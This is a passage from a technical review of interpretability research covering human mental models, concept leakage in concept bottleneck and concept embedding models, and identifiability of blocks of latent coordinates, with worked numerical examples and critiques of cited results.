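| Distances and directions, with colour kept separate | Passes | Fails |
| Both | Passes | Passes |

So whether a mixed representation counts as interpretable depends almost entirely on what we assume about the person reading it. The properties that Barbiero and colleagues give as examples, such as linearity, sparsity and monotonicity, describe the form of a rule, not its content. As with D2, accepting the rotated code but not the hue-mixed one requires an assumption about people, here that their class of mental models lets them add x to y but not x to hue. The four symmetries allow such a class, but we can't use them to determine which people have it.

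### Whose mental models?

Barbiero and colleagues assume that the properties of the person's mental models are already known. They report no user study and don't explain how to find those properties for a particular doctor or engineer. They respond to the objection that interpretability varies too much between people and tasks for any universal definition. They argue that because three of their four symmetries refer to a specific person, a universal definition can still give different results for different people. This is a fair reply, but anyone who applies the definition still has to measure the properties of that person's mental models, which is hard.

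They also consider the objection that the four symmetries might miss something, for example because researchers disagree on what "simple" means. They answer that others can add symmetries later. Effort seems a likely candidate, because a rule that a person can reason with in principle may still be too slow to use, as the diagonal sliders were for the student in Ross and colleagues' pilot.

People also cannot check every input. A picture of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. That is far too many to check, although Barbiero and colleagues are wrong that it exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about fifty orders of magnitude larger. Summarizing the picture in a smaller code reduces the number, but a code with continuous coordinates still has infinitely many values, so any test on people can only sample them.

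*Foundations of Interpretable Models*, the earlier version of the proposal, sets a looser standard by treating interpretability as a matter of degree. A model is partly interpretable if the person's predictions match its outputs for some inputs. Suppose someone ignores the polar code's angle and says "right" whenever the distance is more than 3.5. On a grid where x and y each run from 1 to 6, they would be correct for 24 of the 36 positions. Researchers could measure a score like this for real people and use it to compare mixtures. The earlier version also accepts that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable person and translation, so a good score for one reader is weak evidence about another.

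A person's class of mental models also changes. In the reconstruction study, people improved most consistently from the early questions to the later ones with the true-factor models and the β-TCVAE with labels. They were learning the codes as they used them, so a mixture that someone can't follow at first may become readable with practice.

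## Concept bottleneck models and the harm done by unwanted mixing

In a concept bottleneck model, the decision depends on named coordinates, and an expert can correct them one at a time. If a coordinate called "black wings" also carries information about a bird's bill, an explanation that cites black wings is misleading, and correcting the coordinate may make the model's answer worse. Researchers call this extra information concept leakage.

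### From picture to concepts to answer

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. A concept encoder turns a picture into one number per concept, usually the probability that the concept is present. A label predictor then computes the answer from these numbers alone. The training data must include concept labels as well as answers. A common test set is CUB, which contains photographs of 200 bird species. Koh and colleagues prepared a version with 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as "black wings".

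The label predictor is often a weighted sum. If z_j is the number for concept j and w_yj is the weight of that concept for answer y, the score of the answer is

s_y = Σ_j w_yj z_j

and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a model has to choose between species A and B using "black wings" and "long bill". The weights are 3 and 1 for A, and −1 and 2 for B. The encoder gives a photograph 0.2 for black wings and 0.9 for a long bill, so A scores 1.5 and B scores 1.6, and the model slightly prefers B. An expert who sees that the wings are in fact black sets the first number to 1. The scores become 3.9 and 0.8, and the probability of A rises from 48% to 96%.

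*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes three ways to train the two networks. In independent training, the predictor learns from the true concept labels rather than the encoder's output. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the predictor then learns from its output. In joint training, both learn at once. The predictor can learn to use any extra information in the encoder's output with sequential or joint training, but not with independent training.

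Accurate concept predictions don't rule out leakage. As Espinosa Zarlenga recounts, in 2021 Margeloiu and colleagues examined maps of the pixels that mattered to concept encoders, and found that an encoder can predict a concept well while relying on features that don't belong to it.

### Shape and size coordinates that reveal position

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, tested for leakage on dSprites. They trained a bottleneck model to represent shape, size and rotation, using full labels, on sprites near the centre of the picture. They then moved the sprites towards two opposite corners and trained a linear classifier to predict the corner from the concept coordinates. If the coordinates encoded only shape, size and rotation, the classifier would do no better than chance, because these factors do not depend on position.

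A second test repeated a 2021 experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues. The models learned two concepts, "4" and "5", from images of only those handwritten digits. A classifier then had to use the two coordinates to decide whether other digits were odd or even.

Both tasks have two equally common answers, so Marconato and colleagues measured leakage as 2 · |accuracy − ½|. This score is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect accuracy. The accuracies in the table are calculated from these scores.

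| Test | Model | Leakage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Concept bottleneck model | 28% | 64% |
| Digits | GlanceNet without rejection | 30% | 65% |
| Digits | GlanceNet | 2% | 51% |
| Sprites | Concept bottleneck model | 80% | 90% |
| Sprites | GlanceNet without rejection | 98% | 99% |
| Sprites | GlanceNet | Negligible | About 50% |

A GlanceNet is a variational autoencoder with a classifier attached. Its coordinates are divided into named ones, which feed the classifier, and unnamed ones, which only help to reconstruct the image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and a simple code, as in any variational autoencoder, but also correct classifications and named coordinates that match people's labels. The prior has one bell curve per class, whose centre is that class's typical example.

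The network also rejects a picture as unfamiliar if it redraws the picture badly or if the picture's code lies far from every typical example. Marconato and colleagues set each threshold so that 95% of the training pictures passed, which means at least 90% passed both.

The rejection step accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Without it, a GlanceNet leaked at least as much as the ordinary bottleneck model, and Marconato and colleagues conclude that disentanglement and alignment alone were not enough. In the digit test, the full network rejected about 85% of the pictures, and the researchers gave each rejected picture a random answer. If the classifier had kept its 65% accuracy on the other 15%, overall accuracy would have been 0.85 × 50% + 0.15 × 65%, or about 52%. Rejection alone would then have given a leakage score of about 4.5%, close to the reported 2%, without any change to the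 coordinates.

Rejecting a picture warns people not to trust its concepts, but its coordinates remain as contaminated as before. On familiar pictures, GlanceNets were compared with bottleneck models 15 times, using sprites, images of a robot arm and photographs of celebrities, with different amounts of concept labelling. GlanceNets had better alignment, as measured by linear DCI, in 13 comparisons and similar accuracy in 14.

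### Tails, fur and the cause of leakage

The sprites leaked information when they appeared in places the encoder had never seen, but leakage also occurs on familiar pictures. Havasi and colleagues (2022) describe a model that must tell cats from dogs using only "tail" and "fur". Most cats and dogs have both, so the two concepts should be useless for the task. But suppose the encoder gives fur a probability of 0.93 for cats and 0.97 for dogs. Both count as "yes", but a predictor can still use the difference to tell the animals apart.

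Havasi and colleagues attributed the leak to the use of continuous values for concepts. A yes-or-no concept needs only two values, so the values in between can carry other information. Rounding both probabilities to 1 would remove the leak in this example.

Marconato and colleagues disagreed in 2023, attributing leakage to a failure of content-style separation. Content is the set of factors that the named coordinates should represent, and style is everything else. The two are separate if setting the style to new values while holding the content fixed leaves the named coordinates unchanged. Here, tail and fur are the content, and whatever distinguishes cats from dogs, such as the shape of the face, is style. If the coordinates for tail and fur don't change with the face, they can't help tell the animals apart, however finely graded they are.

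A continuous coordinate need not leak, since it could be 0.95 for every animal with fur, and rounding does not always prevent leakage. Suppose the encoder outputs only 0 or 1, and recognises fur on every dog but misses it on a fifth of the cats. An output of 0 then always means the animal is a cat. If cats and dogs are equally common, the coordinate carries 0.11 bits about which animal it is. The account by Marconato and colleagues also covers this case, but saying that the coordinates respond to style comes close to restating that they leak, whereas Havasi and colleagues identify something that an engineer can change.

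Content-style separation also fits the block view better than the strict view, because it does not require the named coordinates to be disentangled from one another. If position is the content and hue is the style, the first two rotated coordinates pass the test and the first two hue-mixed coordinates fail. In effect, the test uses two blocks, one that a person should be able to read and one for the rest.

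### Leakage in bits

Marconato and colleagues turned this idea into a measure, which they call Λ. Suppose that the label Y depends only on style, as the corner does in the sprite test. Λ compares the best predictor of Y that can use the named coordinates with the best one that can't use the picture at all:

Λ = max E[log q(y | x)] − max E[log r(y)]

Here q(y | x) is the probability that the first predictor assigns to the correct label y of picture x using only the named coordinates. The second predictor assigns y the probability r(y), which does not depend on x. E averages over the pictures, and each maximum is over all possible predictors of its kind.

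Before measuring leakage, the experimenter has to set the style by intervention. Otherwise, if large sprites appear mostly on the right, a clean size coordinate can seem to leak information about position.

Suppose a binary label is balanced and the best predictor is right 75% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions. It should assign a probability of 0.75 to each answer it gives. With base-2 logarithms, its average score is 0.75 × log 0.75 + 0.25 × log 0.25 = −0.81. A predictor that ignores the picture assigns both labels a probability of 0.5 and scores −1. The difference, Λ, is 0.19 bits out of a possible 1.

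Assuming symmetric errors, the same formula converts the bottleneck model's leakage scores to 0.06 bits for the digits and 0.53 bits for the sprites. These are lower bounds on the information in the coordinates, since a better classifier might extract more.

According to Proposition 2 of the 2023 paper, Λ lies between two amounts of mutual information:

I(M; Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(G_style; Y)

Leakage, Λ, is at least the information that the named coordinates M contain about the label and at most the information that the style factors G_style contain about it. If the encoder is deterministic, Λ equals the lower bound. By Proposition 3, Λ is zero if the named coordinates contain no information about the style factors, so aligned representations can't leak. This argument only requires that the named coordinates don't mix with outside factors, so it also covers block-wise alignment.

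The converse would be more useful in practice, because researchers usually measure leakage to find out whether the coordinates are clean. Marconato and colleagues also claim that Λ can be zero only if the coordinates contain nothing about the style, but their argument reverses an inequality. They write that the data-processing inequality, the rule that processing can't create information, gives I(M; Y) ≥ I(M; G_style). The label depends only on the style, so the coordinates can't contain more information about the label than about the style, and the result should be I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; G_style). The reversed inequality appears in both the preprint and the version published in *Entropy*.

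Zero leakage for one task doesn't prove that the concepts are clean. Suppose that a sprite is at the top or bottom and on the left or right, each chosen by a fair coin flip, and that a coordinate named "size" actually holds the vertical position. The coordinate contains one bit of information about position. But if the task label is "left" or "right", the coordinate contains no information about the label, so Λ is zero.

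The corner test can also miss contamination. Both x and y increase from the bottom-left corner to the top-right one, but their difference stays about the same, so a "size" coordinate that contained y − x, like the second coordinate of the rotated code, could pass. Researchers can avoid this by testing several labels or by trying to predict the hidden factors directly. If the label identifies the style completely, I(M; Y) equals I(M; G_style), and zero leakage does rule out contamination.

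### Leakage between named concepts

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, introduced two scores based on information theory. The concepts-task score concerns extra information about the answer, and the interconcept score concerns extra information about other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga states the two kinds of leakage as inequalities. If C_i is the true label of concept i and Ĉ_i is the model's representation of it, they are

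I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y) and I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)

These definitions use no interventions. They allow for correlated concepts by subtracting the information that the true labels already share. Suppose half of birds have black heads, half have black backs, and the two agree for 80% of birds. Knowing the head colour then gives 0.28 bits about the back. A coordinate for "black head" may carry that much about the back, and only the excess counts as leakage. This method can miss some leakage, because a coordinate that is unreliable about the head but picks up a little directly from the back could also carry exactly 0.28 bits about the back.

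When applied to single coordinates, the interconcept definition requires strict disentanglement. If we name the first rotated coordinate "x", it counts as leaky because it also carries information about y. As with the disentanglement scores, the rotated code passes only if we choose to treat position as one concept.

Researchers already make such a choice when they correct bird concepts. The 112 concepts in CUB form 28 groups of mutually exclusive options, such as the possible wing colours. In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, a correction sets a whole group at once. Changing "black wings" to yes while leaving "white wings" at yes would give the predictor a combination that was absent from its training data.

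### How a correct correction can do harm

When a concept's coordinate also holds other information, correcting it can make the prediction worse, because setting the coordinate overwrites that information. Suppose species A and B both have black wings, but the encoder gives "black wings" a probability of 0.95 for A and 0.75 for B. A predictor trained on these numbers may learn to predict A for values above 0.85. If an expert then confirms that a bird of species B has black wings and sets the coordinate to 1, the predictor changes its answer from B, which was correct, to A.

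Independent training prevents this, because the predictor is trained only on 0s and 1s. But it then cannot tell the two species apart, since both have black wings. The leak harmed the expert but improved accuracy, because the list of concepts lacked something the task required.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls such a list incomplete. A list C is complete for a task if the picture X adds almost no information about the answer Y once the concepts are known, or I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0. If nobody labelled "scales", for example, a model can't reliably recognise reptiles. Incomplete lists are common because labels are expensive and researchers can't foresee every concept a task may need. The full CUB list is complete by design, because Koh and colleagues gave each species its own profile of concepts. To study incompleteness, Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the 112 concepts.

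With this shorter list, corrections barely improved several kinds of model that allow leakage, including jointly trained models that represent concepts by unbounded scores and models with many extra, unnamed coordinates. Some of these models did improve with corrections when the list was complete. Correct labels for named concepts may therefore help little when a model has learned to base its predictions on other information.

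### Giving each concept a vector

Some researchers deliberately let extra information through the bottleneck. A hybrid model adds unnamed coordinates to it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced the concept embedding model in 2022, which replaces each concept's single number with a vector, a list of numbers that can hold more than whether the concept is present.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*, describe how the model builds these vectors. For each concept, it computes one vector c⁺ for "present" and another, c⁻, for "absent", both from the picture. It then estimates the probability p that the concept is present and combines them:

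c = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

Suppose that for one photograph, c⁺ = (1, 0.6) and c⁻ = (−1, 0.4), and the model assigns black wings a probability of p = 0.2. The predictor receives 0.2 × (1, 0.6) + 0.8 × (−1, 0.4) = (−0.6, 0.44). If an expert says that the wings are black, p becomes 1 and the predictor receives (1, 0.6). The first number clearly indicates that the wings are black. The second can still carry other information about this bird, because c⁺ also comes from the photograph. In an ordinary bottleneck model, the same correction would leave only the information that the wings are black.

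During training, the model also receives random corrections, so the predictor learns to use them. Espinosa Zarlenga's results suggest that this training matters. With 22 bird concepts, concept embedding models responded to corrections at least about as well as independently trained bottleneck models, which hardly leak. When trained without random corrections, they largely stopped responding to corrections.

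A vector is a block of coordinates for one concept, and it satisfies block-wise alignment only if the extra information it carries belongs to that concept. If the other numbers describe how dark the wings are, a person could reasonably regard them as part of the same concept, but if they describe the bill or the background, the vector mixes across blocks. Rewarding correct answers does not favour the first kind of information over the second, because any detail that predicts the species helps the model.

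### An argument for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues in the 2026 paper that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. He calls leakage benign if one can split each concept's representation into a part that corrections change, C̄_i, and a residual part, R_i, in a way that satisfies two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual parts together contain everything about the answer that the concepts lack.
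- **Localization:** I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i), where "−i" means all the other concepts. Once the rest of the representation is known, the correctable part adds as much about the answer as the concept itself does.

Suppose four equally common species differ in two independent traits, wing colour (black or not) and bill shape (curved or not), and only wing colour has a named concept. If the residual holds only the bill shape, it supplies one of the two bits needed to identify the species and the wing coordinate supplies the other, so both conditions hold. If the residual also holds a copy of the wing colour, the wing coordinate adds no information and localization fails. A predictor could then use the copy instead of the wing coordinate, in which case an expert's correction to that coordinate would not change the prediction.

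This kind of leakage keeps the named information and the rest in separate parts, so it is much tidier than the examples that gave leakage a bad reputation, and close to what block-wise disentanglement requires. The argument therefore supports adding an unnamed block to the named ones, but not letting a coordinate called "fur" vary with the shape of the face.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty for wrong answers when every concept is set to its true value. He proves that minimising this penalty achieves sufficiency, assuming that corrections are already localized and that the predictor can represent the right probabilities. He hypothesises that localization arises because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from the coordinates that corrections change is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere. In an experiment that supports this,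 he took an ordinary network with no reward for predicting concepts, chose 22 of its neurons, and set them to the true concept values while applying the penalty. The network learned to respond to corrections. When neurons were not set, a neuron's activation was also higher for a picture with its concept than for one without it about 81% of the time.

His main example compares a hybrid model that has 22 named coordinates and 500 unnamed ones with an independently trained bottleneck model that has only the 22 concepts.

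| Measure | Hybrid with penalty | Independent bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Correct species | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept ranking (50% is chance) | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The hybrid was also more accurate after corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, compared with 4.5 for two independent bottleneck models trained from different random seeds and 2.0 for a hybrid trained without the penalty. He asks why people who call the independent model interpretable should not say the same of the hybrid.

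The hybrid's extra 26 percentage points of accuracy come from 500 unnamed coordinates, so no explanation in terms of the 22 concepts can account for them. The comparison of weights doesn't show that these coordinates matter little. If five concepts each have a weight of 1 and 500 unnamed coordinates each have a weight of 0.05, none of the unnamed ones makes the top five, but their weights add up to 25, compared with 5 for the concepts. An unnamed coordinate with a small weight can also have a strong effect if its values are large.

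Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial, but replies that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain a non-leaky model's answers either. The list doesn't fully explain how the encoder arrives at the concepts, but in an independent model with strictly yes-or-no concepts, the concepts do determine the answer. An auditor who wants to know whether a decision used a person's sex can inspect the named concepts and the encoder's errors in them. The auditor would have far more to check with 500 unnamed coordinates. Most people would probably take the extra accuracy when identifying bird species, but the less accurate model could be the better choice for a regulated decision.

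### When the background changes

In the 2026 argument, Espinosa Zarlenga sets aside shortcuts, where a model relies on an accidental pattern such as the background of a photograph. Espinosa Zarlenga considers them a legitimate concern, though a general problem of neural networks. But leakage gives shortcuts a particular route into concept-based models and makes them harder to correct.

Cai and colleagues tested whether the vectors of a concept embedding model depend on the background. They used TravelingBirds, a version of CUB with altered backgrounds, and compared the vectors for the original and altered pictures by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The vectors changed substantially even though only the background differed. The vectors for one example concept also varied a great deal from bird to bird.

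The background result is clear evidence of cross-block mixing, but the variation between birds is harder to interpret. Two birds with black wings may differ in the shade or extent of the black, and concept embedding models use vectors so that they can record such differences. Low similarity could therefore reflect either useful detail about the concept or unrelated information.

Experts can't easily repair the damage. In the formula for the vectors, setting p to 1 selects c⁺, which the model computed from the picture with the strange background, so the correction fixes the concept but leaves the contamination. In an ordinary bottleneck model, setting the coordinate to 1 removes both the error and anything else the coordinate held. The vectors keep that extra information even in unfamiliar pictures, where it can mislead the model instead of helping it.

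Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues named this problem in the title of a 2025 paper, *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*. Espinosa Zarlenga cites the paper as evidence that leakage may severely reduce the effect of corrections when the pictures differ from the training data. Its model, MixCEM, explicitly separates the part of a representation that belongs to the concept from a residual part. MixCEM's training also includes a penalty similar to the one in the 2026 paper.

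Cai and colleagues propose a different remedy, RECEM. A second encoder collects what is irrelevant to the concepts, such as the background, in a separate vector. Training discourages this vector from predicting the species and from depending on the concept vectors. A decoder has to rebuild the network's internal representation from both, so that neither loses too much information. The method also blends vectors for the same concept from different pictures to make them more alike. Cai and colleagues report that RECEM outperformed the existing models they tested, especially when the background changed, and responded better to corrections.

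RECEM does not aim to remove all leakage. Because the separate vector must not help predict the species, training pushes information about the species into the concept vectors, as Cai and colleagues intend. A vector for "black wings" could therefore stop encoding the background but still encode the shape of the bill. That would make the model more robust without making the vector easier to interpret.

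### Concepts with pictures attached

In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) try to make unwanted mixing visible to the user. Their model cuts a picture into parts, such as a region of hair. It compares each part with a set of learned example images, called prototypes, and assigns it the concepts of the most similar one. The researchers pass only yes-or-no values to the predictor to avoid the leakage that can occur with continuous values.

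A table lists every prototype next to its concepts. If two prototypes have the concept "red", then for this model "red" means that some part of the picture looks like one of those two images. A person can inspect the images, relabel a prototype whose concepts are wrong, or delete one that shows only background.

The table would be misleading if a prototype's internal code contained information its image did not show. To prevent this, the model turns each code into an image and computes a new code from that image alone. Halfway through training, the researchers also replace each prototype with the most similar part of a real training picture, so that people see realistic images. The researchers report accuracy similar to leading concept bottleneck models.

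Unlike ordinary bottleneck models, this lets people check what a concept means, but they still have to notice the problem. If every prototype in the table for "grey hair" also shows wrinkled skin, the viewer has to suspect that the model may be responding to the skin. Yes-or-no values also still leak information when the encoder's mistakes follow a pattern, as in the example of the cats whose fur it missed.

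The prototypes also tie concepts together. When a user corrects one concept, the model can rule out every prototype that disagrees with the correction, which may change several other concepts. Colamonaco and colleagues consider this an advantage, because one correction can fix several mistakes. Corrections work well if the concepts that share a prototype also occur together in the new picture, but otherwise correcting one concept can introduce an error in another.

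## Recovering and editing whole blocks of coordinates

In a concept bottleneck model, labels fix what each named coordinate means. Without labels, the coordinates can differ between training runs. One network might learn the plain code for an object, while another trained on the same pictures might learn the rotated code. A property of a representation is identifiable if the data and the training method determine it, so that it is the same in every network that solves the training task perfectly. Several methods determine which concepts go into which block of coordinates, but not how they are arranged inside each block. Editing such a block can still have the same effect in every network, but that doesn't make the block readable.

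### What training leaves open

In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) explain why different factors can produce the same pictures. Suppose a decoder f draws each picture from its factors z. For any invertible map v, a new decoder that applies v and then f draws the same picture from the new factors v⁻¹(z), because f(v(v⁻¹(z))) = f(z). These new factors could be the hue-mixed code, for example.

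The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues showed that assuming the factors are independent does not help recover them. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) adds that a suitable nonlinear map can turn even dependent sources into independent outputs, so independent outputs are poor evidence that a method has found the original sources.

Researchers get around the problem by restricting the decoder or assuming more about the factors, which rules out most choices of v. Some choices usually remain, so a method is guaranteed to recover the factors only "up to" a set of allowed changes. Formally, if two models produce the same distribution of pictures, an allowed change must convert one into the other. The table shows which of the four codes could result if the true factors are x, y and hue.

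| Changes that remain possible | Codes that could result |
|---|---|
| Reordering the coordinates and changing each by its own invertible function | Plain |
| Any invertible change within position and within hue | Plain, rotated, polar |
| Any invertible linear change | Plain, rotated, hue-mixed |
| Any invertible change | All four |

Strict disentanglement needs a guarantee like the first row. The second row allows within-block mixing but no cross-block mixing.

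### Blocks that vary independently

Independent subspace analysis, which Hyvärinen and Hoyer applied to natural images in 2000, finds blocks from the statistics of the data. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* describes the usual set-up, in which the observations are x = Ae, where A is a fixed invertible matrix and e contains the hidden sources. The sources form blocks that are independent of one another, but sources within a block may be dependent.

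Suppose an object's position is spread evenly over a disc and its hue is independent of position. An object at the far right must be near the middle vertically, so x and y depend on each other. Rotating the axes does not remove this dependence. The analysis therefore keeps x and y together and separates hue from them.

According to *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance*, the method recovers the blocks up to their order and an invertible linear map within each. Whitening the data, which removes correlations and gives every coordinate the same spread, leaves only rotations and reflections possible within a block. For position, this allows the rotated code but not the polar one, so a person can follow the remaining freedom fairly easily.

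But the blocks depend on the data. If most red objects are on the left, hue depends on x and ends up in the same block. If the objects are spread evenly over a square instead of a disc, x and y are independent and the analysis can separate them. Real pictures also rarely satisfy the linear assumption, because moving an object does not change the pixels in proportion to the distance.

*Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) extends the approach to nonlinear mixing. Under further assumptions, its theorem guarantees recovery of some sources individually and others only as blocks. Within a block, the recovered coordinates may be any invertible function of the true sources, including functions far harder to follow than a rotation.

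### Content that survives an alteration

Contrastive learning trains an encoder on pairs of altered versions of the same picture, such as two crops or two recoloured copies. The encoder learns to give the two versions similar codes and different pictures different codes. To explain what this recovers, *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) divides the factors into content, which the alterations never change, and style, which they may change. The content is block-identified if the learned code ĉ equals h(c) for some invertible map h, where c is the true content. The code then contains all of the content and nothing else about the picture.

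In the version closest to common practice, the encoder g minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where x and x̃ are the two versions of a picture. The distance term penalises any response to style. Suppose position is the content and the alteration raises the hue by 0.1. The first two hue-mixed coordinates change from (5, 1) to (6, 0), a squared distance of 2, while the first two rotated coordinates stay the same. The entropy term, H, is larger when the codes are spread more evenly over their range. It prevents the encoder from giving every picture the same code and rewards it for keeping all the content.

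The proof assumes that the factors produce the picture through a smooth map with a smooth inverse, that nearly every combination of factors can occur, and that each style factor has some chance of changing. The researcher must also know how many factors are content. The factors need not be independent, and content may influence style. For example, an animal's species could affect its colour.

On simulated data with five content and five style factors, the code explained at least 98% of the variation in content under every condition. When all the factors were independent, it explained about 7% of the variation in style. When the style factors were correlated with one another but independent of content, it explained 37%, so the code must have kept some information about style. The figure rose to 80% when content influenced style, but some of that is unavoidable because content then predicts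 style.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also trained encoders on rendered images of seven kinds of object, using common alterations of those images. The table shows how well the codes predicted three factors; a score of 1 is perfect.

| Alteration | Kind of object | Object's position | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

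The choice of alterations therefore influences what counts as content, but does not control it precisely. The code predicted the kind of object poorly when the alteration was colour distortion, even though distorting the colours does not change what the object is. Cropping does change where the object appears, but the code still predicted position fairly well when small crops were combined with colour distortion. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that it can be difficult to design alterations that leave particular factors unchanged.

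Even with perfect alterations, the theorem guarantees recovery of the content only as one block. If colour is the only style, then shape, position and rotation all share the content block, and the theorem allows them to mix in any invertible way, though a person would hardly consider them compatible concepts.

### Pictures that add up

Lachapelle and colleagues restrict the decoder instead. An additive decoder draws a separate image from each block and adds the images together:

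f(z) = Σ_B f^(B)(z_B)

where z_B is the part of the code in block B. Their example is a scene with two balls, each with its own horizontal and vertical position. The guarantee is that each learned block describes one ball, although the axes for a ball's position may differ from the true ones.

A simpler case shows why adding images can separate the balls. Suppose the balls move only up and down, at heights z₁ and z₂, and a model uses mixed coordinates u and w, with z₁ = u + w and z₂ = u − w. If one pixel has brightness z₁², that equals u² + 2uw + w². The term 2uw cannot be split into a part that depends only on u and a part that depends only on w, so an additive decoder cannot produce this brightness from the mixed coordinates.

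If the brightness were z₁, it would equal u + w, and the mixing would go unnoticed. Linear decoders therefore give no guarantee. A pixel with brightness z₁² + z₂² would not reveal the mixing either, because the cross terms cancel and leave 2u² + 2w². The proof rules out such cases by assuming "sufficient nonlinearity", which requires the first and second derivatives of the separate images to be linearly independent across the pixels. For two balls that move in two dimensions, this takes at least ten pixel values.

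If the true decoder is additive and sufficiently nonlinear, and the learned decoder is additive and reconstructs every picture perfectly, then near any given arrangement each learned block depends on only one ball. Each block depends on the same ball across all the training arrangements if two more conditions hold. The training data must include a gradual path between any two of its arrangements, and each block's own decoder must draw different images for different positions. The balls' positions don't have to be independent of each other.

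Lachapelle and colleagues used images of two balls to test how well each learned block predicted the position of its ball, with a maximum score of 100. Additive decoders averaged 92.2 when the balls' positions were independent and 99.9 when they were dependent, compared with 53.9 and 78.1 for ordinary decoders. Both kinds of decoder reconstructed the images accurately, so reconstruction error would not have revealed the difference.

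Additive decoders also make it easier to edit one block at a time. In another test, the balls moved only vertically, and no training picture showed both in the upper half. The additive decoder could still draw such pictures, because each ball had appeared in the upper half separately during training.

The method cannot draw one ball partly hiding another, because it adds images together and so cannot remove the hidden part. The researchers left such pictures out. They also specified the blocks in advance and left open whether a method could learn them.

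### Captions that overlap

*SmartCLIP* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses captions to separate blocks. It modifies CLIP, a network that learns to give pictures and their captions similar codes. A caption usually mentions only part of a picture. For the same picture of a teddy bear, one caption might mention the bear and its pen, and another the bear and its chair. For each caption, SmartCLIP learns a mask, a list of 0s and 1s that selects the coordinates of the picture's code relevant to that caption. It is trained to find the smallest masks whose selected coordinates match the caption's code.

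The theorem recovers the block that any caption selects, up to an invertible map, as well as the unions and intersections of such blocks. If the three coordinates stand for bear, chair and pen, a caption that mentions the bear and the pen has the mask (1, 0, 1), and one that mentions the bear and the chair has the mask (1, 1, 0). Their intersection is (1, 0, 0), so the theorem recovers "bear" even though neither caption mentions the bear alone. The theorem does not cover subtraction, so these two captions do not guarantee a separate block for the pen.

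The theorem assumes that pictures and captions come from their codes through smooth invertible maps, and that every mask can occur with every possible content. For example, bears of all shapes must appear in pictures whose captions mention pens. Xie and colleagues suggest writing more captions per picture to come closer to meeting the second assumption.

Caption writers therefore influence the blocks by choosing what to mention together. This brings the blocks closer to human concepts than statistical independence does, although two unrelated things that always appear together in captions would still share a block. SmartCLIP raised the accuracy of finding pictures by long descriptions from 78.2% to 98.7%. This does not confirm the theorem, because retrieval can improve without the coordinates matching the concepts.

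### Attaching names with few labels

A recovered block still needs a name. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, do this with labelled examples instead of interventions. They assume that another method has already put each factor in its own coordinate, in an unknown order and on an unknown scale, and that these factors are the concepts people want. To find the coordinate for concept i, they predict its labels C_i from all the coordinates at once by minimising

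(1/n)‖C_i − Φβ‖² + λ√p Σ_j ‖β^j‖

Here n is the number of labelled examples, and Φ contains p features of each coordinate, such as its value and its square. The weights on the features of coordinate j are β^j, and λ sets the strength of the Group Lasso penalty, which tends to set all the weights of an unhelpful coordinate to zero at once. The concept is assigned to the coordinate with the largest remaining weights, and a final matching step ensures that no two concepts share a coordinate.

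The number of labelled examples that guarantees a correct match grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts. With one feature per coordinate, a 5% chance of failure, and the same noise and required accuracy, going from 10 concepts to 100 raises this number by about 40%. The proof assumes that features of different coordinates have correlations below about 0.07. Real data rarely meets this condition, but the method also worked in tests with much higher correlations.

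The table shows the percentage of concepts that the linear version matched to the wrong coordinate. It covers two kinds of data and three methods for learning the coordinates, all variational autoencoders.

| Data | Source of the coordinates | 10 labels | 20 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated time series | DMS-VAE | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Simulated time series | iVAE | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% |
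| 3D images | CITRIS-VAE | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% |
| 3D images | iVAE | 45% | 24% | 0% | 0% |

Twenty labels were enough in the best case, but with poorly separated coordinates even 1,000 left some mistakes.

The main theorem covers single coordinates. A theorem in the appendix extends it to blocks if researchers already know the blocks and each block corresponds to one concept with a single numerical value. Researchers could therefore use it to identify the block for temperature, but not to match a block to a position with both x and y values.

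The extension also assumes that the concept is a sum of functions of the separate coordinates. This holds in the rotated code, where x is the difference between the first two coordinates divided by √2, but not in the polar code, where x is the distance multiplied by the cosine of the angle. Fokkema and colleagues have a more flexible version that can combine a block's coordinates in ways like this, but it has no guarantee for any finite number of labels.

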